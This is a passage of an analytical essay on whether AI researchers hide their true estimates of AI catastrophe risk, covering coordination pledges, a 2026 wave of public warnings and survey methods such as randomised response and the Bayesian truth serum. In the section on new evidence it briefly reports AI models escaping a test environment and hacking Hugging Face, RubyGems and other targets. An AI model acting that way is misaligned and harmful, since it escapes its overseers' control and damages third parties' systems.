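John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. In game theory, a fact that everyone knows is common knowledge only if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

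Suppose that Ana and Tom both work at an AI company and each would like to refuse to work on a dangerous training run. If both refuse, the company has to listen and each gains 5 units. If only one refuses, that person loses a job, worth 10 units. Carrying on is worth 0. If q is the probability that Tom refuses, Ana should refuse only if

5q − 10(1 − q) > 0,

which means that q must be above two thirds.

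A friend now tells Ana in confidence that Tom is worried about the run, and separately tells Tom the same about her. Each knows that the other is worried, but Ana doesn't know that Tom has heard about her. For all she knows, he thinks she is content and will carry on, in which case he will carry on too. So she keeps working, and he does too, for the same reason. If they instead see each other's names on a public letter, that uncertainty disappears. Each then has reason to expect the other to act, though they might still lose their nerve.

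Before September, anyone could read in anonymous surveys that many AI researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, but nobody could tell from the surveys whether a particular colleague was one of them, or had read the results. The July letter supplied names, but for a milder claim. Schulman was talking about the possible need for coordination, and people with very different probabilities of doom can agree on that.

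Coxon and Hubinger made the stronger claim in front of a huge audience. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September (Forlini, 2026). The number of people was smaller, since many will have seen the post more than once. But X shows the view count under each post, so people who read it could see that many others had too.

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg reports that in that time the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. A senator who already feared extinction might have kept quiet because voters would find the subject bizarre, and could now assume they had heard of it. This is conjecture, and it fits Cruz better than Sanders, who had already asked AI companies in August to pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance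 AI could kill us all?*. Still, it illustrates how a public statement can change what people say and do without changing their private beliefs about AI, even if nobody had lied before.

### A pledge that nobody has to sign first

Two months before the July letter, a forum member suggested a way to spare worried employees the risk of going first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* sets out a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to pause work on making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of each leading company made the same promise. They could pause by taking leave, walking out or insisting on doing only safety work. A website would verify their identities. Until the condition was met, it would keep their names secret and publish only the number of pledges at each company, without naming the companies.

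The earlier example of ten researchers shows why this might work. In the group that stayed silent, one researcher would speak unprompted, two would speak once two others had, and the remaining thresholds ran from 3 to 9. Only the first spoke. Now suppose all ten are offered a pledge to speak that takes effect once three people sign. The three with the lowest thresholds can sign safely, because each will speak only if at least two others do too. Once those three speak, the person with a threshold of 3 joins them, then the person with a threshold of 4, and so on until all ten have spoken. In general, a pledge that takes effect at N names can succeed if at least N people have thresholds of N − 1 or less.

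The actual proposal is much more demanding. It requires N people at each of seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, so one reluctant workforce could block it. Participants could lose their jobs, and a foreigner on an American work visa would then have about 60 days to find another sponsor. The organisers would also have to verify where people work without alerting their employers, and the proposal includes no real way to do this. One reader calculated that the less cautious companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would need the help of staff at Elon Musk's xAI. He also suspected that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers.

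The public totals would be informative even if the pledge never took effect, because promising to risk one's job is a bigger commitment than signing a letter. But a low total would be ambiguous, since it might mean that few researchers are worried, or that worried researchers distrust the website, need their visas or think a walkout would achieve nothing. It could also discourage the next person, who would see that only three colleagues had signed.

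The July letter avoided these difficulties because signing it required no sacrifice. That may be why so many people signed, but it also makes their signatures weaker evidence of how worried they are.

### New evidence, old numbers and a share sale

Several people may have become more worried at the same time because they saw the same evidence. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks. Marks and Benton mention such incidents, and Hubinger wrote that AI systems were speeding up AI research faster than Anthropic had expected. If each person reacted to this evidence independently, the disclosures would not count as a cascade under Kuran and Sunstein's definition.

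Shared evidence explains the direction of these statements better than their timing. The Hugging Face attack had been public for weeks when Coxon resigned, whereas Hubinger replied to Coxon in less than an hour and a half. Two further disclosures came too late to have prompted either Coxon or Hubinger. Anthropic announced a fourth break-in by one of its models on 9 September, and the news that OpenAI agents had attacked the software repository RubyGems came on 11 September (Rai, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). Most likely, the events of the summer made people more worried, and Coxon's post determined when some of them said so.

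Similar estimates were already public. More than three years earlier, Fortune (2023) had quoted Christiano's estimate of up to a 50-50 chance of doom. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all given figures of at least 10%, and Nolan notes that Hubinger's is similar to the median that researchers gave in 2022 for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control. Olson observes in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Anthropic's leaders had been known for years to think AI could annihilate civilisation.

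On this view, only the audience was new. Lichtenberg compares the more than 100 million views of Coxon's post with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about a million for Sharma's in its first two days. He suggests that anger about data centres had made people more receptive. By September 2026, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre near them. He also thinks that an availability cascade may have helped the warning spread, and that cascades often start by chance.

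The audience had probably changed, but the message had changed too. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike complained that safety had taken second place to products, while Coxon said that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone. A senior colleague confirmed Coxon's claim that evening. It would have startled even readers who had never thought about data centres, and people who worry about electricity bills don't necessarily worry about extinction.

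The third explanation is commercial. Anthropic was reportedly aiming to go public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios found that many people called Hubinger's post either a disastrous blunder or calculated fear marketing. Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics had also suspected a marketing motive behind earlier warnings.

This explanation fits the posts badly. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares and attacked the company. Hubinger told prospective investors that their money would go towards something his employer did not know how to control, which is an unlikely way to promote a share sale. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic had issued no corporate response by the morning of 9 September, though a company might stay silent whether it was pleased or alarmed. Commercial motives fit the July letter better, since executives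 signed it and the leading company could benefit if everyone had to slow down, but an executive who sincerely feared losing control of AI would also have signed it.

The word "cascade" suits the public's reaction better than the researchers' statements. Coxon's post prompted others to speak, but we have no sign that they exaggerated to please anyone, or that each new speaker put more pressure on the next. Of the six people who spoke from 8 September onwards, only Hubinger and Hinton gave a percentage in the statements quoted here. Hinton accepted a figure already in the news and added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Hubinger gave only a minimum, as Karnofsky did in 2016. Someone who believes the risk is 60% can truthfully say "more than 10%", so even Hubinger's unusually frank statement does not reveal his estimate.

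### How far to trust Coxon's account

Coxon's remark about executives is directly relevant to whether people understate their worries, because he says he heard the same people talk in private and read what they told the press. But he is only one witness, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. He named nobody and gave no figures, so we can't compare a particular executive's private estimate with a public one.

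Coxon's colleagues confirmed some of his claims better than others. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all support his claim that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger's number covers the decade to 2036, while Coxon spoke of the end of this decade, so someone could accept Hubinger's number and still think Coxon's date is too early. Benton's report of terrified colleagues supports Coxon's claim about private fear.

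None of the three specifically said that executives tone down their words for the press. Hubinger's "correct here" may have covered that claim, and so may Benton's comment, quoted by Lichtenberg, that Coxon's account was "broadly accurate". If senior employees are the most worried, as Marks says, they would also have the most to hide, but some of them were hiding very little. Amodei had publicly given a 25% chance of things going really badly, and he and several other leaders had signed the July letter.

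The witnesses are not independent of one another either. All three who backed Coxon had worked on safety at Anthropic, and Hubinger had been Benton's manager. They can say little about OpenAI, where Coxon thought many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That view is hard to reconcile with his broader statement that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone.

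Critics have mostly disputed the danger rather than Coxon's account of what people say. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Olson that he doubts AI will improve itself as explosively as Anthropic expects. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* objects to Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous, and mentions a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. Either objection could be right even if every executive at Anthropic is privately terrified. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was concerned that it would have to.

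Nolan points out that both companies will have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they publish before selling shares. But lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus and seldom attach probabilities, so a mention of extinction would be weak evidence of what an executive believes. Internal messages or recordings of staff meetings would be more useful, especially if they included a probability and dated from the same weeks as an interview, but the companies are unlikely to publish them voluntarily.

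### The alarm grows in November

By November, the most worried people in the safety community sounded even more alarmed. Mother Jones quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expected AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027 "after all". Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone or something would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

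These statements are mainly about timing. A person can start expecting a disaster in 2027 instead of 2035 without changing their probability that it will ever happen. Christiano's "reasonable chance" might mean 5% or 40%, so we can't tell how it compares with the 22% he gave in 2023 for an AI takeover.

They did have new evidence to react to. On 5 November METR published a report based on the 11 weeks four of its researchers had spent at Anthropic. From scores on well-specified tests, they concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. But Anthropic had redacted the most important data, which it considered proprietary. One sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much", and Cotra herself called for far more and better evidence.

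OpenAI soon published richer data about its own work. Using a similar measure, its researchers found only a small increase in the rate of progress, although staff considered AI assistance very valuable. This encouraged critics who take AI seriously but doubt that it will run out of control. They point out that recent gains came with very large increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue, and that success on simulated tests is often hard to detect in real applications.

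The people raising the alarm also know one another well. Cotra and Christiano are married, and Benton had announced in September that he was joining METR. METR does not take money from AI companies, but it acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. One of the Anthropic report's co-authors declined a job offer that the company made during the project. These ties make the fears of three people in this circle weaker evidence than the fears of three strangers would be, though they don't suggest that anyone is insincere.

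The community had not settled on the most frightening view either. Mother Jones described the six-month scenario as an outlier and reported that most people in these circles still expected extreme risks to be a few years away. Sceptics were also still arguing in public, whereas at Love Canal people who questioned the danger risked being treated as accomplices to a cover-up. The OpenAI results gave worried people a reason to worry slightly less. If some of them lowered their estimates in response, that would be good evidence that they were following the data rather than each other. Mother Jones mentioned nobody who had done so, but its article appeared within days of the results.

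## How falsified estimates could be detected

Jacob Coxon says that AI executives sound calmer in the press than in private, while critics say that safety researchers sound more worried than they are. More interviews would not settle either charge. Researchers who study drug use or prejudice have the same problem, and have developed ways to estimate how many people are hiding something without identifying them. Nobody appears to have published a study applying these methods to p(doom). The closest studies are experiments on question wording, which show how easily wording changes people's answers but not whether people believe the answers they give.

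### With and without a name

The cleanest way to detect falsified estimates is a randomized experiment. A survey team first gets everyone's agreement to answer either anonymously or by name. It then randomly picks half of them to answer anonymously and tells the other half that it will publish their answers with their names. Because the assignment is random, both groups should have about the same mix of optimists and pessimists and defer to colleagues about equally. If the named group gives different answers, the prospect of publication probably caused the difference. Comparing published estimates with anonymous surveys would give much weaker evidence, because the two come from different people who answered different questions.

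The experiment would not need a huge sample. The answers of the 1,321 researchers who responded to AI Impacts' general question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, according to Kauk. If N people with that spread are split into two equal groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 2 × 23/√N, which is 5.3 points for 75 people and 1.2 points for 1,580. Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than about twice the standard error, so a survey of 75 people could detect average shading of 11 points or more, and one of 1,580 could detect shading of 2 or 3 points.

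The team should compare the spread of the answers as well as the averages. Pressure from an outside norm moves the average, but pressure to be near the group's own average only narrows the spread, as in the earlier example of five people. Comparing only the averages would miss falsification caused by the second kind of pressure.

A third group would make the test more informative. Some respondents would expect their answers to appear in a machine-learning newsletter, others would expect them to appear on a safety forum, and the rest would answer anonymously. If the forum group averaged 35% and the newsletter group 15%, comparing both with the anonymous average would show which audience was being given distorted estimates. This would answer the question raised earlier by the executive who told colleagues 35% and the press 15%, but only for the average respondent, not for any individual.

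Some people may drop out when they learn that they have been assigned to the named group, and those with embarrassing estimates have the most reason to. The team would have to count the refusals and work out how much they could have changed the result. People may also think harder about an answer that will carry their name, in which case part of the difference between the groups would come from extra care rather than falsification. The anonymous group also has to believe that their answers can't be traced to them, which may be difficult in a laboratory of twelve people, where a job title and an age can identify someone.

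### Hiding the answer in a count

A respondent who distrusts promises may still trust a method that never asks for his answer. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four ordinary statements and report only how many are true of them:

- I reviewed a conference paper this year.
- I cycle to work.
- I expect to change employers within two years.
- I finished a novel last month.

Half the respondents see four statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth: "I think the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century is above 25%." Suppose the first group reports an average of 1.9 true statements and the second 2.2. Because respondents were assigned to the groups at random, the fifth statement should account for the extra 0.3, which means that about 30% of the second group agree with it. If only 18% of similar people say so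 when asked openly, about 12% are hiding that view.

Someone who reports "3" has not revealed whether they accept the fifth statement. Only a 5 or a 0 reveals that, so the ordinary statements should be chosen so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise, because the counts also vary with people's cycling and reading habits. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has a standard error of 2/√N, which for 75 people is 0.23, or 23 percentage points. A result of 30% would then be compatible with anything from nobody to about three quarters of the group holding the opinion. A direct question to the same 75 people would have a standard error of about 5 points, which the list experiment would need roughly 1,600 people to match.

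AI Impacts has enough respondents for a list experiment, but the safety community may be too small. The two surveys of that community in 2020 and 2021 invited 135 and about 117 people. Even if all 135 had answered, a list experiment would have had a standard error of 17 percentage points. Each list also tests only one cut-off, so finding out how many people hold estimates above 10%, 25% and 50% would take three lists and even more respondents.

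The method also does not help someone who worries more about the field's reputation than his own. The total will appear in the results, and if he fears that an alarming total will cause a panic, he can leave the fifth statement out of his count.

### Letting a die decide

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a method now called randomised response. Each respondent secretly rolls a die. If it lands on 1 to 4, she says whether the statement "my p(doom) is above 25%" is true. If it lands on 5 or 6, she says whether "my p(doom) is 25% or lower" is true. The surveyor hears a yes or a no without knowing which statement it refers to.

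Let π be the share of people above 25%, and q the chance of getting the first statement, here two thirds. The share who say yes is then

y = qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π),

which gives

π = (y − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

If 46.7% say yes, the estimated share of people above the cut-off is π = (0.467 − 0.333)/0.333, or 40%. A person who said yes has a 57% chance of being above the cut-off, compared with 40% for the group as a whole, so her answer reveals little about her own estimate. The standard error is 17 percentage points for 75 people and just under 4 for 1,580, slightly smaller than in the list experiment.

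The method relies on people following the instructions for their die roll. Suppose one respondent in ten finds the procedure suspicious and says no whatever he rolls. The share of yeses falls to 42%, and the formula then gives 26% instead of 40%. A few noncompliant respondents can therefore make worry look much less common than it is, or more common if they prefer to say yes.

A version for percentages would suit p(doom) better. Each respondent secretly draws a card with a whole number between −50 and 50, adds it to her estimate and writes down the total. If she writes 62, her estimate might be 12% or 90%. The cards average zero, so the average answer still approximates the average estimate. With 75 people whose estimates vary as much as those of AI researchers, the average answer would have a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 2.7 without the cards. The surveyor could compare that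 average with the one from a group who gave their names. The method gives the least protection to people with extreme estimates, who may have the most to hide. For example, anyone who writes 140 must have an estimate of at least 90%.

### Paying for honesty nobody can check

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards people for answering honestly and does not disguise their answers. Respondents answer a question and also predict how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents say that their p(doom) is above 25%, while the typical prediction was 20%. They each score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and the others each score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

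Honest answers earn higher expected scores because people's own views are evidence about other people's. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example that can be adapted to worry about AI. Researchers start out thinking there is a 70% chance that worry is widespread in their field, in which case 80% of them are worried, and a 30% chance that it is rare, in which case 10% are. A worried researcher counts her own worry as evidence and expects 76% of her colleagues to be worried, while an unworried one expects 34%. The worried researcher therefore thinks the group will underestimate how common worry is, because the unworried will predict too little of it. If the group is very large, she expects to score 0.19 by admitting her worry and −0.24 by denying it.

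In a group of three, the same researcher expects a payment of −0.45 for telling the truth and 0.30 for a false denial, so the serum rewards lying. How large a group has to be for honesty to pay more depends on what its members expect of one another, which the survey team doesn't know.

Witkowski and Parkes offer a variant that works for three or more people. It raises a second respondent's prediction if the first respondent said yes and lowers it if she said no, then pays the first respondent according to how well the result forecasts a third respondent's answer. If the second respondent predicted 34%, a yes raises the forecast to 68% and a no lowers it to zero. A worried respondent thinks the third person is probably worried too, so she wants the forecast raised and has to tell the truth to raise it. But the variant handles only yes-or-no questions, and three honest answers are very little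 evidence of what a whole field believes.

Some evidence suggests that the original serum works on real people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise invented items, and people answered more truthfully when their pay depended on it. A survey of AI researchers could do the same by adding a made-up concept to a list of real ones such as instrumental convergence. This would show how many people pretend to know the arguments, but not whether they misreport their probabilities.

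In a study published in 2012, Prelec and two colleagues applied the serum to scientists. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at American universities to ask whether they had ever used any of ten questionable research practices. About 2,150 responded, all anonymously. The team told a random group that its donation to a charity of their choice would increase with the truthfulness of their answers, as measured by the serum. It told the others only that it would make a donation.

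| Practice | Admitted in the ordinary survey | Admitted with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of what a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as one predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The serum changed answers most, compared with the ordinary survey, for practices that psychologists found hard to defend. Of the ten rows, only the second and third show a difference clearly larger than chance could produce, once we allow for the number of comparisons. The serum group received a request to be truthful and a reason to comply, so the request alone may explain part of the difference.

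This method is harder to apply to p(doom). The team assumed that higher rates of admission were more accurate, which is reasonable because few psychologists would confess to fraud they had not committed. With p(doom), neither a high nor a low answer is clearly the embarrassing one. If the serum raised researchers' estimates from 10% to 15%, they might have stopped understating their estimates to fit in with machine-learning colleagues, or the request for honesty might have changed how they thought about the question.

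It would be better to ask researchers about the falsification itself, with a question such as "Have you ever told someone a lower p(doom) than the one you held?" Surveyors could also ask about higher numbers. The psychologists also estimated how many of their colleagues had used each practice and how many of those would admit it. If 12% of AI researchers admitted to understating their p(doom), and respondents thought only 40% of those who had done so would admit it, the true share would be about 0.12/0.40, or 30%. For falsified data, averaging the admission rate with estimates from the two kinds of guesses gave 9%, five times the admission rate. Such guesses may be little more than gossip, though, and after the publicity of September 2026 many researchers might repeat Coxon's view of their colleagues.

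Forecasting tournaments have used a related method, reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) presents as a way to test how well people predict other forecasters' judgments when nobody can check the facts. It suits questions about extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid for a correct forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asks whether the experts in the 2022 tournament might have been subconsciously protecting their reputations, and describes the rewards, including those for predicting other people's forecasts, as an attempt to control for such biases. But a forecaster who believes 20% and expects everyone else to say 3% earns more by predicting 3%. The method can show whether people misjudge their peers, as readers did before Bensinger's survey, but it gives them no reason to reveal their own estimates.

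### What Delphi feedback does

Delphi panels remove some reputational pressure but still let opinions converge. In September 2025, the experts on the panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the risks they knew about. In October they saw anonymized comments and histograms of the panel's ratings, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

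Nobody could think less of a particular expert because of a rating, so the experts had little reason to falsify theirs. But the histograms showed each expert where the majority stood, which could still draw them towards it. The form also came filled in with each expert's earlier answers, which had the opposite effect because it took no effort to leave them unchanged.

The study's main text doesn't give figures for how far the ratings moved between rounds. Even with feedback, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm after all three rounds. Longer discussions have had similar results. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate in the 2022 tournament did not materially change the estimates of either the specialists or the superforecasters. *Results from an Adversarial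 Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later attempt with a worried group and a sceptical one, whose estimates of existential catastrophe were roughly 20 percentage points apart. The organisers looked for near-term events that would narrow this gap, and expected one of the best to narrow it by about one point.

A Delphi panel could still help to separate deference from falsification if its organisers also asked panellists for a final estimate to publish under their names. The researcher in the earlier example, whose independent impression was 60% and whose peers averaged 10%, would write 60% in an anonymous first round. After seeing her peers' answers, she would write about 45%, still anonymously. For publication under her name, she would write 35%. The first drop is deference and the second is falsification. To rule out other causes, the organisers should randomly choose some panellists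 not to see their peers' answers and some to stay anonymous throughout.

### How many opinions are 44 opinions?

Even if every respondent is honest, agreement among their estimates may be weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. The error of the average shrinks as the group grows if people's errors are independent, but people who have all read the same books may share a mistake that averaging won't remove.

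Suppose that each of n people's estimates has an error with variance σ², and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

An average of m independent opinions would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Bensinger's survey had 44 respondents. If the correlation between their errors was 0.2, they count as 44/(1 + 43 × 0.2), or about 4.6 independent people. However large the group, this number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 here.

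| People asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 44 | 44 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

With ρ = 0.2, going from 44 respondents to 1,580 adds the equivalent of less than half an independent opinion. A 45th member of the same community adds about a hundredth of an opinion, while an equally well-informed outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds a full one. This is a good reason to consult people outside the AI safety community, provided they know something about AI.

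Nobody knows the correlation (ρ) between people's errors in p(doom), and it can't be estimated from the spread of their answers, because a shared error moves every answer by the same amount. If the correlation is 0.2, the shared part of the error is typically half as large as the personal part. At that correlation, if AI researchers' personal errors have a standard deviation of 23 points, their average could easily be 11 or 12 points off in either direction, and surveying more of them would not help. The correlation could be measured on forecasts that can soon be checked, such as next year's benchmark scores, but people whose errors about benchmarks are correlated may not have correlated errors about extinction.

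### One number from 241 models

The clearest case of agreement that reflects few separate opinions comes from language models. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question, five times at each setting. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'.

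The close agreement among the 241 models is weaker evidence than the same agreement would be among 241 people who had each studied AI separately for years, because developers train their models on much of the same text, including published estimates of this risk. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations, and more may have drawn on them without mentioning it. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and warns that the models may convey a consensus that people do not have. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, all 241 together would provide only as much information as about 1.1 independent models.

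However, 10% was neither the median nor the mean answer to the same question in the 2023 survey, so the models are not simply repeating its result. They may be reproducing a blend of what people have written, or the familiar round number. Developers also shape how their models answer sensitive questions, which could make the numbers similar even if the models weren't trained on the same text.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. When models reasoned for longer, their best guesses hardly changed, but the upper ends of their plausible ranges rose by a few points. Better models might be evaluating the arguments, or they might just have memorized more of what worried people have published. Kauk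 suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training. Newer models also agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points among those released from March 2026 onwards, compared with 5.5 among earlier ones. A person who asks several chatbots may therefore get 10% from all of them and feel more confident than he should.

### When to defer

Someone with an hour to think about AI risk would be foolish to trust her own number over those of people who have studied it for years. Deferring to others makes sense when they know things she doesn't, reached their views at least partly on their own, and have said what they think.

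The effective number of opinions gives a rough idea of how far a researcher should move towards her peers' average. Suppose her independent impression is 60%, the average among 44 peers is 10%, and she considers herself as reliable as any one of them. If all their errors were independent, she should give her own view a weight of 1 in 45, which gives 11%. If her peers count as 4.6 people whose errors are unrelated to hers, she should give her own view a weight of 1 in 5.6, which gives 19%. If she has read the same things as her peers and shares their mistakes as much as they share one another's, her weight is again 1 in 45 and the result is 11%, but she should be much less confident in it than if all the errors were independent. She should move less if she suspects that her peers reported numbers closer to 10% than they believed.

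Deferring helps the person who does it, but it can make the stated numbers less useful to everyone else. Suppose ten researchers speak in turn, and each after the first gives equal weight to his own impression and to the average of what the earlier speakers said. Everyone is honest, yet the first speaker's impression gets 35% of the weight in the average of the ten stated numbers, and the last speaker's gets 5%. If the first to publish was an optimist, as Bensinger suspected had happened with AI risk, the group will look more optimistic than its members' own impressions are.

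Speakers can prevent double counting by giving both their independent impression and their all-things-considered estimate, as Hinton did in June 2024. Listeners can then average the independent impressions, and speakers can still act on their all-things-considered estimates. Giving both may also make it easier to be candid. A researcher who says "the arguments alone leave me at 50%, but people I respect are lower, so I act on 20%" has stated an unpopular number while showing that he is not a fanatic.

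People often find it hard to say what they would have thought without hearing anyone else's opinion, particularly after ten years in the field. They can also falsify that estimate as easily as any other. A research group can at least have its members write down their estimates before discussing them, then reveal them all at once. Newcomers are especially worth asking in their first week, before they have learned which answers their colleagues find strange.
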